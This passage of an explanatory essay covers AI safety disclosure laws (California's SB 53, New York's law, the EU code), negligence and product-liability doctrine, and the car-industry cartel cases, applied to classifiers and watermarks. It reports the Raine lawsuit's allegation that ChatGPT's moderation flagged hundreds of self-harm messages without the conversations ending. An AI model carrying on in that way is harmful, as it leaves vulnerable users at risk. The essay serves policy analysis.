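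SB 53's more extensive requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must explain how it tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the dangers it finds, and how much it uses outside evaluators. It can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger the public, but it must describe why and keep the full version for five years. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that size, so bad publicity would probably worry it more.

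These rules require companies to disclose only part of their testing methods. California requires a company's framework to describe its approach to testing, but the company doesn't have to publish its questions or scoring rules, so a rival couldn't rerun the test. New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, though not to publish those records. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's.

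The EU code goes furthest, because companies that sign it agree to give the AI Office a description of how they ran their evaluations and random samples of the inputs and outputs. The office can use these to spot a test that was too easy, but competitors and university researchers don't get them. The office could also learn which methods work best across the industry and recommend them to everyone, but it would have to avoid revealing one company's secrets to another.

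All three sets of rules focus on severe dangers. In SB 53, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company could comply fully with the law and never mention a text watermark or a classifier for flattery. The company also writes its own framework, which gives it some reason to promise less.

SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to managers with the power to act. That might help an engineer whose company hides an alarming result. The law doesn't clearly protect an engineer who takes the result to an outside evaluator such as METR, the kind of contact at issue in OpenAI's dispute with Tomek Korbak.

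### Liability for a safeguard left unused

Lawsuits can make withholding expensive. American courts have long held that a business can be negligent for leaving out a safety device even if its competitors do the same. In 1928 two tugs towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast ran into a storm, and two of the barges sank. The tugs lacked working radios, so their crews missed weather warnings that had sent other tugs to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court still found the owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

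The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea as a formula. A business is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a misuse classifier would cost $2 million a year and prevent a 5% annual chance of a $100 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million a year, which is more than the classifier costs, so the company should run it. If the classifier cost $8 million a year, leaving it off would not be careless by this test.

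A company is worse off in court if it knew its product was dangerous. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages after a Ford Pinto caught fire in a collision. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the danger to the fuel tank, and the company had not made fixes that would have cost a few dollars a car.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, made a similar argument about a classifier when they sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that the company's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm, yet nothing had ended the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If a court accepted the parents' argument, companies would have a much stronger reason to act on what their classifiers flag.

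They might also have a reason not to build the classifier. Imagine that a company can spend $1 million developing one. There is an even chance that it will work well enough to use, which would save the company $4 million. The project is worth starting, with an expected gain of $1 million. Now suppose that a failed prototype in the files would add $3 million to the company's expected legal costs, because a lawyer could present it as a safeguard the company knew about and refused to use. The expected result becomes

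0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 − 1 = −$0.5 million

and the company is better off never looking.

US evidence law deals with a related problem. If a shop repairs a broken stair after someone falls, the injured person generally can't use the repair to prove that the shop was careless, since otherwise owners might hesitate to fix things. The rule only covers improvements made after an injury, so it doesn't cover a prototype that a company abandoned before anyone was hurt. Courts could reduce the incentive to stay ignorant by also treating a failure to investigate an obvious danger as carelessness, and by giving weight to a written, good-faith reason for shelving a tool.

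Secrecy will soon be less useful to European companies in court. New EU product liability rules apply to products, including AI and other software, that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, a judge can order a company to hand over relevant evidence and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses.

Liability gives companies a much stronger reason to release some tools than others. Someone harmed by a chatbot can sue and point to a classifier that might have helped. It is hard to see who would sue over a missing text watermark. A teacher loses some time, and an honest student may lose a place in the class ranking, but neither could easily prove how much they lost or that a watermark would have prevented it. Moving liability between companies may not change much either. Tsoy extended the supply-chain model to make the AI provider liable for accidents and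 found a situation similar to the original one, perhaps because the provider and its business customers bargain over the fee and can use it to shift the cost to each other.

### What happened when car makers cooperated

If companies fear going first, an obvious remedy is to let them agree to act together, as the imaginary Alder and Birch could. But the car industry's example suggests that they might also make harmful agreements.

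In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four big American car makers, alleging that since 1953 they had conspired not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. They had agreed to share patents without charging royalties. A company that must give its invention to every rival gains little by inventing it first. The government also alleged that they had agreed to install new devices only on a common date.

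In 1964 the car makers said they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That June California approved four devices from independent suppliers, which made controls compulsory on the 1966 models. By August the car makers had announced that their own systems would be ready for that model year. They settled the federal case in 1969 without a trial or an admission of guilt, and the consent decree barred them from agreeing to restrain the development or installation of pollution controls.

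In the second case, BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about AdBlue, a liquid used to clean diesel exhaust. A bigger tank lets a car use more of the liquid and remove more nitrogen oxides between refills. From 2009 to 2014 the companies coordinated tank sizes and how far a car could travel on one filling. All of them had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but the European Commission found that they had avoided competing to do so. In July 2021 it fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel.

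The companies in the AdBlue case broke competition law by agreeing how good a legal product would be. The case didn't concern the software that Volkswagen used to cheat in emissions tests, and the Commission found no evidence that they had colluded over it.

AI companies could make the same mistake with detectors. If several of them agreed to mark all chatbot text by a certain date, each would still be free to mark it sooner or to offer teachers better access. But if they privately agreed that nobody would open a text detector to schools unless the law required it, that would look a lot like the agreement on AdBlue tanks, because it would stop any company from winning customers or praise by doing better than the minimum. There is no public evidence that AI companies have made such an agreement. If they did, a reward like the one Daimler received for reporting would give each of them a reason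 to expose it.

This affects what companies can safely discuss in groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. Members who warn each other about a new jailbreak can still compete on the defence. Sharing confidential launch dates for safety features is much riskier, because members could use the dates to make sure that nobody launches early. Public minutes, outside observers and an explicit right to do more than the agreement requires would make abuse harder.

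Companies can also use competition law as an excuse for doing nothing. In the AdBlue case, the Commission told the companies which parts of their cooperation had raised no concerns, including a standard filler neck for the tank and joint work on quality standards for the liquid. A standard way to send a text to every company's detector is much more like the filler neck than the agreement on tank size.
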